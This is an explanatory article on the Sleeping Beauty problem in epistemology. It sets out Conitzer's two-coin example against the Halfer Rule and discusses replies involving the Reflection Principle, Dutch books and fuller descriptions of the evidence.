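# Conitzer's Two-Coin Example Against the Halfer Rule in the Sleeping Beauty Problem

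## What is the Halfer Rule, and why would anyone adopt it?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and epistemology about what a rational person should believe when she has lost track of the time. Most philosophers who write about it answer either one third or one half, and those who answer one half call themselves halfers. The Halfer Rule is a method for revising beliefs that gives one half in the original puzzle and also applies to other cases. Vincent Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against the rule with a two-coin variant of the puzzle.

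### The original experiment

Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) started the philosophical debate. Elga credits the problem's name to Robert Stalnaker, who learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

The experiment runs as follows. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she cannot tell one waking from another. She knows all these arrangements beforehand. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.)

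When Beauty wakes, it could be Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, or Tuesday after Tails. Everyone agrees that on Sunday her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair. They disagree about how she should divide her credence among the three possible wakings, and how she should revise it if someone then tells her that it is Monday.

| Position | Credence in Heads on Sunday | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
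|---|---|---|---|
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirders | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Thirders often point out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow Heads. Elga also gives an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two Tails wakings deserve equal credence. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could toss the coin after that waking, and her credence that a fair coin yet to be tossed will land Heads should be 1/2. The two Monday wakings therefore deserve equal credence too, which means each of the three wakings gets 1/3.

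The Lewisian halfer is named after David Lewis, who replied to Elga in 2001. Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so in Lewis's view waking gives her no evidence that bears on the coin, and her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2. She splits the other half evenly between the two Tails wakings, giving each 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and her remaining credences of 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

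Double halfers accept Lewis's reason for answering 1/2 on waking, but they agree with Elga that the answer is 1/2 once Beauty learns it is Monday. They hold that learning the day tells her where she is in the experiment, and that in this experiment her location has no bearing on how the coin landed.

### Centered and uncentered propositions

The double halfer's reasoning depends on a distinction between two kinds of belief. "The train leaves at 9:10 on the third of May" is a claim about the world, and its truth does not depend on who considers it or when. Philosophers call it an uncentered, or *de dicto*, proposition. "It is now 9:05" is a claim about the speaker's own place in the world, which makes it a centered, or *de se*, proposition. A passenger could know the timetable and the movements of every train that day and still not know what time it is now, and so not know whether to run.

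The Sleeping Beauty problem is hard because Beauty must decide how centered evidence, such as "Today is Monday," should affect her belief in an uncentered claim, such as "The coin landed Heads."

Conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, does not work for beliefs about one's place in the world, so those beliefs need another rule. Conditionalizing means setting the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the new evidence to zero, then scaling up the remaining credences, in their old ratios, until they sum to 1. A possibility at zero stays at zero, so certainties are permanent. Christopher Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, shows why this is a problem for beliefs about the time. Someone watching an accurate clock at 9:00 is certain that it is 9 o'clock. A minute later they should give up that certainty, but conditionalization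 provides no way to do so.

As Conitzer points out, even knowing for certain whether the right answer to Sleeping Beauty is 1/3 or 1/2 would only constrain the general rule, not determine it. For example, the table shows that Lewisian and double halfers give the same answer on waking but different answers once Beauty learns the day. They must be using different methods, and those methods may also give different answers in experiments with more coins or more days, so answering "one half" in Sleeping Beauty does not settle what to believe in those experiments.

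### The rule and how it works

In the Halfer Rule, a possible world is a complete way things might have gone, but it does not specify your place in it. The rule has three steps.

1. Go through the possible worlds and check, for each one, whether it contains at least one moment that fits all of your present evidence, including your evidence about where and when you are.
2. Set the credence of every world that contains no such moment to zero.
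3. Rescale the credences of the remaining worlds so that they sum to 1 and keep their old ratios.

A world W that survives the second step gets the new credence Cr(W)/S, where Cr(W) is its old credence and S is the total old credence of all surviving worlds. The number of fitting moments in a world doesn't affect its new credence, as long as there is at least one.

The original problem needs only two possible worlds, Heads and Tails, and Beauty gives each a credence of 1/2 on Sunday. When she wakes, her evidence is that she is awake in the experiment and cannot tell what day it is. This evidence fits one moment in the Heads world and two in the Tails world. It therefore rules out neither world, so her credences need no rescaling and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

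Now she learns that it is Monday. This rules out the Tuesday waking but neither world, because the Heads world and the Tails world each contain a Monday waking. Her credence in Heads is therefore still 1/2. These three credences are the entries in the double halfer's row.

Under the rule, centered evidence can still change an uncentered belief, but only by eliminating a whole world. If Beauty learned that it was Tuesday, she would rule out the Heads world, which contains no Tuesday waking, and her credence in Tails would rise to 1.

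The rule as stated fixes credences in worlds but not how to divide a world's credence among the moments inside it. Meacham adds that it should be divided in proportion to the prior credences of those moments. If the two Tails wakings have equal priors, each gets 1/4 when Beauty wakes. When she learns that it is Monday, the double halfer moves Tuesday's 1/4 to the Monday waking in the Tails world, which then has the whole 1/2. Lewis instead divides that 1/4 between both remaining wakings, so part of it goes to Heads.

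Under the Halfer Rule, before Beauty learns the day, her credence is 1/2 in the Heads waking on Monday and 1/4 in each of the two Tails wakings. Her credence in Heads on the supposition that it is Monday is therefore 2/3, yet when she learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads is 1/2. Ordinarily the two figures should match. Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, a paper whose preliminary version dates from 2004, argues that they need not, and borrows an example from Thomason. A man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is may believe that, supposing she were unfaithful, he would almost certainly never find out. If he does learn that she is unfaithful, he is certain that he has found out. The example shows that supposing something and learning it can lead to different credences, but not that they do in Beauty's case, so Halpern rests the case for 1/2 on other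 considerations.

### Who holds the rule

The rule existed before it had this name. Halpern takes it from work he published with Mark Tuttle in 1993 on knowledge and probability in computer systems whose parts do not share a clock. In that framework, a "run" is one complete history of a system and a "point" is a moment in a run. Halpern and Tuttle start with probabilities for the runs, discard the runs that contain no point compatible with what the agent knows, and rescale the rest. The compatible points in each remaining run together have that run's probability. Halpern compares this with what he calls the Elga approach, which gives every compatible point the full probability of its run before rescaling, so that a run with two such points counts double. He calls both approaches reasonable but leans towards his own.

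Meacham is committed to the rule and calls it "compartmentalized conditionalization", because it assigns credence first to whole worlds, the compartments, and then to the moments within each. Halpern defends it sympathetically but is less committed. The name "Halfer Rule" comes from a 2010 paper by Rachael Briggs, who compared it with a "Thirder Rule" that multiplies each world's credence by the number of moments in it that fit the evidence and then rescales. Briggs thinks the choice between the two depends on one's theory of rational decision, but counts it in the Thirder Rule's favour that its advice is more stable when one adds irrelevant detail to a case. Some halfers reject the Halfer Rule: Lewis's 2/3 is incompatible with it, and halfers have other general rules to choose from.

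Meacham has two main reasons for adopting the rule. One concerns the passage of time. Each minute, a person replaces all her possibilities about the present moment with new ones, so "it is 9:00" becomes "it is 9:01" in every world she considers. Suppose she thinks worlds A and B equally likely at 9:00 and learns nothing in the next minute except that it has passed. She should still think them equally likely. A method that works directly on moments, as Elga's and Lewis's do on Meacham's reading, guarantees this only with an extra principle linking the new moments to the old. The Halfer Rule doesn't need that principle because it works from her credences in worlds, and the passage of time alone doesn't rule out any worlds.

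The other reason to adopt the rule is how it handles duplicates. Suppose you give a credence of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that someone is steadily manufacturing brains in vats whose experiences are exactly like yours. If extra moments add to a world's credence, as they do for a thirder, your credence in the hypothesis rises as the supposed brains accumulate. It reaches about one half at 999 brains and continues towards certainty, though you have seen nothing to support it. Lewis's method has the opposite defect. If the hypothesis is that scientists keep creating such brains and then destroying them, each round of destruction lowers your credence in it, until you are almost sure it is false. Under the Halfer Rule, neither creating nor destroying duplicates changes your credence. Meacham admits that the rule has strange results of its own in specially constructed cases, and claims only that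 they are less damaging than Elga's and no worse than Lewis's.

Halpern gives an example closer to the original puzzle. The coin is biased to land Heads with probability 0.99, and the researchers wake Beauty once after Heads but 9,900 times after Tails. She goes to sleep almost certain of Heads. By Elga's reasoning, she should wake up almost certain of Tails, with a credence of about 0.99, although she knew she would wake either way. Many people find this hard to accept. A thirder can reply that in a long series of these experiments, about 99 per cent of the wakings would follow Tails. Halpern accepts the arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether to count experiments or wakings, which frequencies alone cannot settle.

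### The Reflection Principle

Halfers also appeal to the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It holds that if you are certain what credence you will rationally have later, you should have it now. Someone who is certain that by tomorrow evening she will have good reason to be 70 per cent confident of rain at the weekend should be 70 per cent confident today. The principle does not apply, for example, to a person who expects to be drunk tomorrow, or to have forgotten something she now knows.

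Thirders appear to violate Reflection. On Sunday a thirder is certain that her credence in Heads will be 1/3 on Monday, so by Reflection it should already be 1/3. But on Sunday it is 1/2, because the coin is fair. Elga, who credits Ned Hall with pointing out this conflict, concluded that Reflection is false. He holds that Beauty is a counterexample even to a version limited to people who will neither receive new information nor suffer any cognitive mishap in the meantime. She gets the drug only after the Monday waking, so her mind is unimpaired on Monday morning. On his account, the date now matters to her opinion of the coin. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday, and the thirder's 1/3 is the average of the two, with Monday weighted at 2/3. This explains where the 1/3 comes from, but a halfer will still ask why Beauty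 should move to a credence she could foresee on Sunday but did not adopt then.

Lewis's view raises the same question. On Sunday, his Beauty is certain that once she is told on Monday what day it is, her credence in Heads will be 2/3, however the coin has landed. Yet her credence on Sunday stays at 1/2. Conitzer thinks this is arguably worse than the thirder's offence, because Beauty knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. She also knew on Sunday that Monday would come, and learning that it is Monday rules out neither Heads nor Tails, which weakens the possible defence that she has since learned the day.

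Having a credence of 2/3 in Heads on learning that it is Monday can also cost Beauty money, as Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008. To use illustrative prices, on Sunday she pays $6 for a ticket worth $12 if the coin lands Tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/2. On Monday, after learning the day, she pays $8 for a ticket worth $12 if it lands Heads, which is fair at 2/3. She has spent $14 and will collect $12 however the coin lands. It is harder to guarantee a thirder a loss in this way. The bookmaker would have to offer the second ticket only on Monday without telling her the day, so he would be using information that she lacks. If she knew his plan, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday.

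Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, says everyone in the debate expects to give up some cherished principle. Thirders give up or modify conditionalization and Reflection, while halfers give up the Principal Principle, which requires matching one's credence to the known chance. This fits David Lewis's halfer, who, after learning that it is Monday, has a credence of 2/3 in Heads for a fair coin that the researchers may not yet have tossed. The double halfer keeps a credence of 1/2 after learning this, but gives up ordinary conditionalization on centered evidence.

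In the original problem, the double halfer's row is the only one in the table that never changes, so it is the only one without a foreseeable change that would violate Reflection. Halpern proves more generally that, under his approach, if a person never forgets anything, her present credence in an uncentered proposition is always some weighted average of the credences she might have at a given later time. Elga's approach does not guarantee this. The condition that she never forgets is a serious restriction in a puzzle about a drug that destroys memories, and Beauty satisfies it only in a model that leaves out the periods when she is asleep. Even so, agreement with Reflection is one of the main attractions of being a halfer, and Conitzer uses the same principle to argue against the Halfer Rule.

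## What happens in Conitzer's two-coin case?

In the original experiment, all of Beauty's wakings are alike, so waking doesn't rule out any possible world. Conitzer's variant adds only a coin for her to look at each time she wakes.

### The set-up

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the researchers toss two fair coins. They wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land, and show her coin one on Monday and coin two on Tuesday. She cannot tell the coins apart, and the drug makes her forget the Monday waking, so she learns how today's coin landed without learning which coin it is or what day it is. She knows the whole procedure beforehand.

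There are four possible worlds. In the table, the first letter is the result of coin one and the second is the result of coin two.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on Sunday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What Beauty sees on Monday | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| What Beauty sees on Tuesday | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees Heads. What should her credence be that the two coins landed the same way? The coins match in HH and TT, so on Sunday her credence in a match was 1/2.

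"The coins match" is an uncentered proposition. Conitzer points out that the example therefore doesn't depend on how a halfer divides a world's credence between Monday and Tuesday.

### Applying the Halfer Rule

Beauty wakes and sees Heads. This evidence fits two moments in HH, one in HT (on Monday) and one in TH (on Tuesday). It fits none in TT, so the credence of TT goes to zero. The other three worlds had 1/4 each, and rescaling gives each of them (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The coins match only in HH, so her credence in a match is now 1/3.

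If she sees Tails instead, the rule eliminates HH and leaves TT, HT and TH with 1/3 each. The coins match only in TT, so the answer is again 1/3.

Her credence that the coins match therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever face she sees. Each face rules out exactly one world, always one in which the coins match. HT and TH remain possible either way, because in both she sees Heads on one day and Tails on the other.

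A thirder counts wakings. Beauty sees Heads on four of the eight possible wakings: two in HH, one in HT and one in TH. The worlds are equally probable, so the four wakings get equal weight. The coins match in two of them, so the thirder's answer is 1/2. Conitzer apologizes for the coincidence that the Halfer Rule gives 1/3 here and the thirder's method gives 1/2, the reverse of their usual answers.

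The answers 1/3 and 1/2 both correspond to real frequencies. If the experiment is run 400 times, with each of the four outcomes occurring 100 times, Beauty sees Heads at least once in 300 runs. The coins match in 100 of those runs, or a third. She sees Heads on 400 wakings, because she sees it twice in each HH run, and 200 of those wakings, or half, are in runs where the coins match. The Halfer Rule treats her evidence as if it were "I see Heads at least once during the experiment". Some defenders of the rule accept 1/3 on roughly that basis.

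### The case for one half

Conitzer thinks the right answer is obviously 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty knew that the chance of a match was 1/2, and she learns nothing about whether the coins match from seeing today's coin. Whichever coin she sees, the other is a fair coin that the researchers tossed separately, so it is equally likely to match or differ.

This reasoning requires fair coins. If each coin had a 2/3 chance of landing Heads, then, as Conitzer notes, seeing Tails would be evidence against a match. The probabilities of the worlds would be 4/9 for HH, 2/9 each for HT and TH, and 1/9 for TT, so on Sunday the probability of a match would be 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The coins match only if the other coin landed the same way as today's, which has probability 2/3 if today's coin shows Heads and 1/3 if it shows Tails.

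Here Beauty's credence changes when she sees the coin, but she cannot predict which way. Today's coin has a 2/3 chance of showing Heads, so her expected credence after seeing it is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, the same as her credence on Sunday. In ordinary learning, too, evidence can raise or lower a credence, but someone who knew beforehand that it would lower hers would have no reason to wait before lowering it.

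Suppose Beauty applies the Halfer Rule to the biased coins. If she sees Heads, she eliminates TT, and HH has 4/9 of the probability out of the remaining 8/9, so her credence in a match is 1/2. If she sees Tails, she eliminates HH, and TT has 1/9 out of the remaining 5/9, so her credence is 1/5. Both credences are below 5/9, the prior probability of a match, so no weighted average of them can equal it.

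| Credence in a match | On Sunday | On seeing Heads | On seeing Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair coins, counting wakings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coins with a 2/3 chance of Heads, Halfer Rule | 5/9 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Coins with a 2/3 chance of Heads, counting wakings | 5/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The foreseeable fall also occurs with biased coins, as long as both faces are possible. Under the rule, seeing either face eliminates only a world in which the coins match, so the credence in a match must go down. Fair coins make the fault easier to see because the correct credence doesn't change at all.

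### From Sunday to the waking

On Sunday, a Beauty who follows the Halfer Rule can be certain that her credence in a match will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday. By the Reflection Principle, her credence should therefore already be 1/3 on Sunday, but it is 1/2 because the coins are fair.

This does not conflict with Halpern's proof about Reflection, which covers only people who never forget anything. In the two-coin case, Beauty may see Tails on Monday and Heads on Tuesday, and by Tuesday she has forgotten the Tails.

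Halpern's discussion also helps explain why the later credences don't average to the present one. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who revises her beliefs by conditionalizing will satisfy a generalized form of Reflection, in which her present credence lies between the lowest and highest credences she might have later. The argument assumes that she will receive exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence in each world. Their probabilities then sum to 1, and her present credence is the average of the later ones, weighted by those probabilities.

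In the two-coin case, the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Seeing Heads is compatible with HH, HT and TH, and seeing Tails is compatible with TT, HT and TH. Each set of worlds has a probability of 3/4, and the two probabilities sum to 3/2 because HT and TH belong to both sets. The rule counts the full prior probability of HT and TH whichever face Beauty sees.

### From the waking to learning the day

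Conitzer then adds that on both days, a little while after Beauty sees the coin, the experimenter tells her what day it is. Suppose she has seen Heads and now hears that it is Monday. Coin one must have landed Heads, so only HH and HT remain. The Halfer Rule gives each 1/2, so her credence in a match is 1/2.

If she hears that it is Tuesday, she learns that coin two landed Heads. That leaves HH and TH, so her credence is again 1/2. The same holds if she saw Tails. In this case, hearing the day always rules out one world in which the coins differ.

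| Credence in a match (fair coins) | On Sunday | After seeing the coin | After learning the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Counting wakings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So while Beauty looks at the coin and waits to hear the day, she knows that her credence will rise to 1/2 whichever day the experimenter names, yet the rule keeps it at 1/3 until then.

Her credences at that moment are consistent with one another. If she divides each world's credence evenly between the wakings that fit her evidence, then after seeing Heads she gives 1/6 to each of the two HH wakings, 1/3 to the Monday waking in HT and 1/3 to the Tuesday waking in TH. Her credence in a match conditional on its being Monday is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, and conditional on its being Tuesday it is also 1/3. It becomes 1/2 only when she learns the day. Halpern defended this gap between her conditional and later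 credences in the original puzzle with the example of a man whose clever wife may be unfaithful. But when that man learns of the affair, he also learns that he has found out, which he didn't expect to happen even if she was unfaithful. Beauty expects the experimenter to tell her the day at every waking, so being told gives her no news beyond the day itself.

In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2023) propose a principle that rules out such a gap. If you don't know whether C is true, but would give X a credence of r whether you learned that C was true or that it was false, you should give X a credence of r now. They call this the Principle of Irrelevant Ignorance and use it to argue against halfers of every kind, with a different variant of the puzzle. In the two-coin case, C is "today is Monday", X is "the coins match" and r is 1/2, so Beauty should have a credence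 of 1/2 that the coins match before she hears the day.

Button and colleagues state the principle in terms of the credence a person would have if she had the information, whether or not that equals her conditional credence. A halfer therefore cannot satisfy it by pointing out that Beauty's conditional credences are both 1/3. Button and colleagues call it a highly restricted version of Reflection, because it concerns what a person should believe at a single time and doesn't require her to plan or predict changes in her beliefs. Someone who doubts Reflection because people forget things or come to reason badly can't object to the narrower principle on those grounds.

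### Comparison with the thirder and with Shangri La

A halfer could reply that thirders violate Reflection too. Conitzer argues that the Halfer Rule's violations are more serious.

In the original puzzle, the thirder's foreseeable change from 1/2 to 1/3 looks like a violation of Reflection only if one considers Monday by itself. Beauty doesn't always wake on Tuesday, and if she could notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of Heads. Conitzer thinks it is illegitimate to treat the two days separately when Beauty cannot tell them apart, so he doubts that the thirder violates any version of Reflection worth keeping.

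When the days in the original puzzle are taken together, the thirder's average credence in Heads equals her Sunday credence of 1/2. There are four equally weighted combinations of coin and day. Her credence in Heads is 1/3 on Monday after Heads, on Monday after Tails and on Tuesday after Tails. On Tuesday after Heads, it would be 1 if she could notice that she was still asleep. The average is therefore (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

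This defence does not help a follower of the Halfer Rule in the two-coin case. The researchers wake Beauty on both days in all four worlds, and her credence in a match is 1/3 each time. There is no sleeping day on which a higher credence could bring the average back to 1/2.

Conitzer considers the rise from 1/3 to 1/2 on learning the day perhaps the worst violation. Beauty stays awake between seeing the coin and hearing the day, remembers everything she knew a moment before, and learns one more fact, whereas between Sunday and Monday she goes to sleep and loses track of the time.

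An earlier objection by Cian Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, also involves a foreseeable change within a single waking. Dorr uses the original one-coin experiment but adds a skylight to the room. The weather on each day is in one of n equally likely states, independent of the coin and of the weather on the other day. If Beauty wakes twice, she has two chances to see any given kind of weather, so whatever she sees is evidence for Tails under a rule that looks only at whether such a waking occurs. Her credence in Heads becomes n/(3n − 1), which is 1/2 when only one kind of weather is possible, 2/5 when there are two, and close to 1/3 when there are many.

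Now suppose she wakes in a state of sensory deprivation, the same on each waking, and opens her eyes shortly afterwards. Before she looks, her credence in Heads is 1/2, and she knows that it will drop as soon as she sees the sky, whatever the weather. Dorr finds it absurd that she should have to look before lowering it. In the two-coin case, Beauty can likewise lie awake for a moment before looking at the coin. The Halfer Rule then gives her a credence of 1/2 in a match until she looks and 1/3 afterwards, so here too the drop from 1/2 to 1/3 doesn't depend on her having slept in between.

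An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Conitzer that an older example, Frank Arntzenius's Shangri La case from 2003, also seems to involve a foreseeable change of credence in someone whose memory stays intact. A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches the city of Shangri La through the mountains (Heads) or by sea (Tails). His hosts leave his memories alone if he comes through the mountains, but if he comes by sea, they replace his memories on arrival with false ones of the mountains. While he is walking through the mountains, he is certain of Heads. Yet he knows that his credence in Heads will fall to 1/2 once he arrives, because he would seem to remember the mountains whichever way he had come.

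Conitzer replies that the traveller loses information even though nobody has tampered with his memory. On the mountain path, he can tell from his experience how the coin landed. In the city, he can no longer tell from his memory of that experience, because he would have an indistinguishable false memory if he had come by sea. His credence falls because his evidence has become weaker. Beauty's evidence only gets stronger when she hears what day it is, because she loses no information and the experimenter would not have altered her memory at that point had the coins landed differently.

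Conitzer does not define a measure of how serious a violation of Reflection is, and twice leaves formalizing the comparison "for another day". The ranking therefore rests on these informal contrasts, and a halfer could dispute it while admitting that both of the changes in credence that the rule produces are foreseeable.

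## Can the Halfer Rule be defended against the example?

Followers of the Halfer Rule can respond to Conitzer most directly by accepting that Beauty's credence in a match should fall to 1/3 when she sees the coin.

### Is the fall to 1/3 an ordinary update?

Defenders who accept 1/3 compare Beauty with someone whose memory is intact. Suppose a friend tosses two coins out of your sight, tells you that one of them landed Heads, and then tells you which one. At first your credence in a match is 1/2. The first statement rules out TT, which seems to leave you at 1/3, and the second rules out either HT or TH, which returns you to 1/2. The same would have happened with Tails. On this view, Beauty's credence changes legitimately, because she receives evidence.

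But the comparison leaves out how your friend chose what to tell you. The same omission makes the two-child problem ambiguous. That problem asks for the probability that a family with two children has two girls, given that one child is a girl. If you asked the parents whether they had at least one girl and they said yes, the answer is 1/3. If you met one of the children by chance and she was a girl, the answer is 1/2, because the child you meet is twice as likely to be a girl if the family has two girls as if it has one.

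The same holds for the coins. Suppose you ask, "Did at least one land Heads?" The answer is yes with probability 3/4, in which case your credence in a match falls to 1/3. If the answer is no, both coins landed Tails and a match is certain. Your average credence after hearing the answer is (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2, as it should be. If your friend instead picks a coin at random and reports its face, a report of Heads is certain in HH and has probability 1/2 in HT and in TH. After a report of Heads, your credence in a match is therefore (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

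If your friend always names exactly one face, no method of choosing the face can make 1/3 correct for both reports, since the two credences must average to 1/2. Beauty sees exactly one coin at each waking, and she didn't ask whether any coin had landed Heads. Her evidence is "I see Heads today", which implies that at least one coin landed Heads but is not the same evidence.

The answer 1/3 looks even worse if Beauty tosses the coins herself, one after each waking. Anyone who accepts it must then say that however her fair coin lands, the result is evidence that her other toss, yesterday's or tomorrow's, has the opposite result.

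A more careful defence makes Beauty's evidence depend on what she was looking out for. If she singled out Tails on Sunday, she learns from seeing Tails that the face she chose has come up. If she singled out neither face, she learns only that the coin landed one way or the other, and her credence in a match stays at 1/2. This account fits a case in which she may bet once per run, at slightly worse than even odds, that the coins differ. If she plans to bet only on seeing Tails, she bets in three of the four equally likely worlds and wins in two of them, so the bet is worth taking. If she plans to bet whatever she sees, she bets in all four worlds, wins in two and loses money on average. But the Halfer Rule gives a credence of 1/3 in a match on seeing either face, whatever she singled out or planned on Sunday, so this defence replaces the rule with a different one.

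### Separating credence from betting

A halfer might instead argue that a credence of 1/3 does no practical harm, because the right price for a bet can differ from one's credence when the bet may be repeated. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains how this argument works in the original puzzle. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one in 2004 in which a halfer pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands Tails, and at each waking pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed Heads. After Heads she has paid 25 and collects 20. After Tails she wakes twice, so she has paid 35 and collects 30, again losing 5.

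Draper and Pust replied that this doesn't work on a halfer who follows evidential decision theory. Under that theory, you judge an option by the results you would expect given that you choose it, including results the choice doesn't cause. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about. Beauty's situation is exactly the same at every waking, so buying the Heads ticket now is strong evidence that she also buys it at any other waking. She therefore expects to gain 10 if the coin landed Heads and lose 20 if it landed Tails, and she refuses the ticket. Briggs later proved that halfers who follow evidential decision theory are safe from Dutch books, as are thirders who follow causal decision theory. But the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, and in the two-coin case she may see a different face on each day.

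Suppose that at every waking, after seeing the coin, Beauty may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coins match. She follows the Halfer Rule and has seen Heads, so she gives HH, HT and TH a credence of 1/3 each. What price *p* is fair?

If she treats her choice as evidence only about other wakings on which she sees Heads, she expects to buy two tickets in HH and one each in HT and TH. Her expected gain is 1/3 × [2(1 − *p*) − *p* − *p*] = (2 − 4*p*)/3, so the fair price is 1/2. If she thinks she would make the same choice on seeing Tails, she expects to buy two tickets in every world. Her expected gain is 1/3 × [2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* − 2*p*] = (2 − 6*p*)/3, so the fair price is 1/3. A causal decision theorist considers only the ticket in front of her, and her fair price is also 1/3.

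Once Beauty learns the day, two worlds remain. She gives each a credence of 1/2 and expects to buy the same number of tickets in both, so the fair price is 1/2 on all three approaches.

| How a follower of the rule decides | Fair price after seeing the coin | Fair price after learning the day | Loss per waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Evidential, choice linked only to wakings with the same face | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
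| Evidential, choice linked to wakings with either face | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

A bookmaker can cause the loss by buying a ticket from her for 1/3 of a dollar after she sees the coin and selling her an identical one for 1/2 after she learns the day. The tickets cancel out, so she loses 1/6 of a dollar each day however the coins landed, or 1/3 over the two days. The bookmaker can offer both trades at every waking, so he needs no information that she lacks.

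The betting defence therefore works only if what Beauty does on seeing Heads gives her no evidence about what she does on seeing Tails. Conitzer argues that this assumption is unreasonable when the two situations are symmetric. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear. Beauty might have been told that different parts of her brain make her decisions on seeing Heads and on seeing Tails, but the defence also has to work if she was told that the face makes no difference.

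Conitzer makes this point with another variant, in which Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. When she wakes in a white room, three worlds remain possible, each with exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each world a probability of 1/3. Before the experiment, she buys a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she may buy a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed Opposite.

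In a white room her credence in Opposite is 2/3. If she expects to make the same choice in white and black rooms, she expects buying to gain her a total of 18 on two tickets if the coin landed Opposite and lose her 24 on one ticket if it landed Grey. The expected gain is (2/3 × 18) − (1/3 × 24) = 4, so she buys. Overall she then loses 2 in every world. Seeing a white room rules out the one world where buying in a black room would have cost her money, which makes the ticket look better than it is. Conitzer adds that the argument still works if she is only 99 per cent sure she would make the same choice in both rooms.

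As Conitzer says, that variant counts against evidential decision theory, since thirders lose the money too. In the two-coin case, the halfer's credence is also at fault. A thirder who links her choices across both faces gives HH a credence of 1/2 and expects to buy two tickets in every world. Her fair price is therefore 1/2 both before and after she learns the day.

A halfer could also deny that a guaranteed loss shows that Beauty is irrational, as *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues for halfers in the original puzzle. But Conitzer's objection doesn't involve bets. Even if Beauty always trades at 1/2, she still believes, while she waits to hear the day, that the coins probably differ, and she knows that she is about to stop believing it.

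### Describing the evidence more fully

The remaining defence is that the rule gives 1/3 only because the example describes Beauty's evidence in too little detail. In an everyday analogue, an uncle tosses two coins, one for each of two siblings. Each sibling learns only how his or her own coin landed, not whether it was the first or the second. A sibling who hears "Heads" might rule out two tails and conclude that the chance of a match is 1/3. But if one sibling is right-handed and the other left-handed, there are eight equally likely possibilities, because either coin could belong to the right-handed sibling. If the right-handed sibling hears "Heads", four of the eight remain, and the coins match in two of them, so the chance of a match is 1/2.

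The statistician Radford Neal applies this idea generally in his approach to such puzzles, full non-indexical conditioning. An indexical is a word such as "I" or "today", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Neal would have Beauty use all of her evidence, including every detail of what she perceives and remembers, but state it without indexicals, as the claim that someone has exactly these experiences at some time. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, a blog post that builds on Neal's analysis, gives the example of a marble on Beauty's nightstand, black on one day and white on the other. When she sees a black marble, she can replace "today" with "the day of the black marble", which refers to the same day no matter who says it or when.

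This is still the Halfer Rule, applied to possible worlds that specify every detail Beauty might notice. To see the effect, suppose that at each waking she also sees a signal that has nothing to do with the coins, such as a number drawn afresh from *N* equally likely values. She sees Heads together with a particular number. In HT and in TH, the probability that some waking fits this evidence is 1/*N*. In HH she has two chances, so the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)² = (2*N* − 1)/*N*². The four worlds began with equal credences, so her credence in a match is

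[(2*N* − 1)/*N*²] / [(2*N* − 1)/*N*² + 2/*N*] = (2*N* − 1)/(4*N* − 1).

This is 1/3 when *N* is 1 and approaches 1/2 as *N* grows. Real wakings differ in countless small ways, so for any realistic Beauty the rule gives almost exactly 1/2, the answer Conitzer wants.

But in the original puzzle, the same signal changes Beauty's credence in Heads to *N*/(3*N* − 1), because it works like the weather in Dorr's skylight example.

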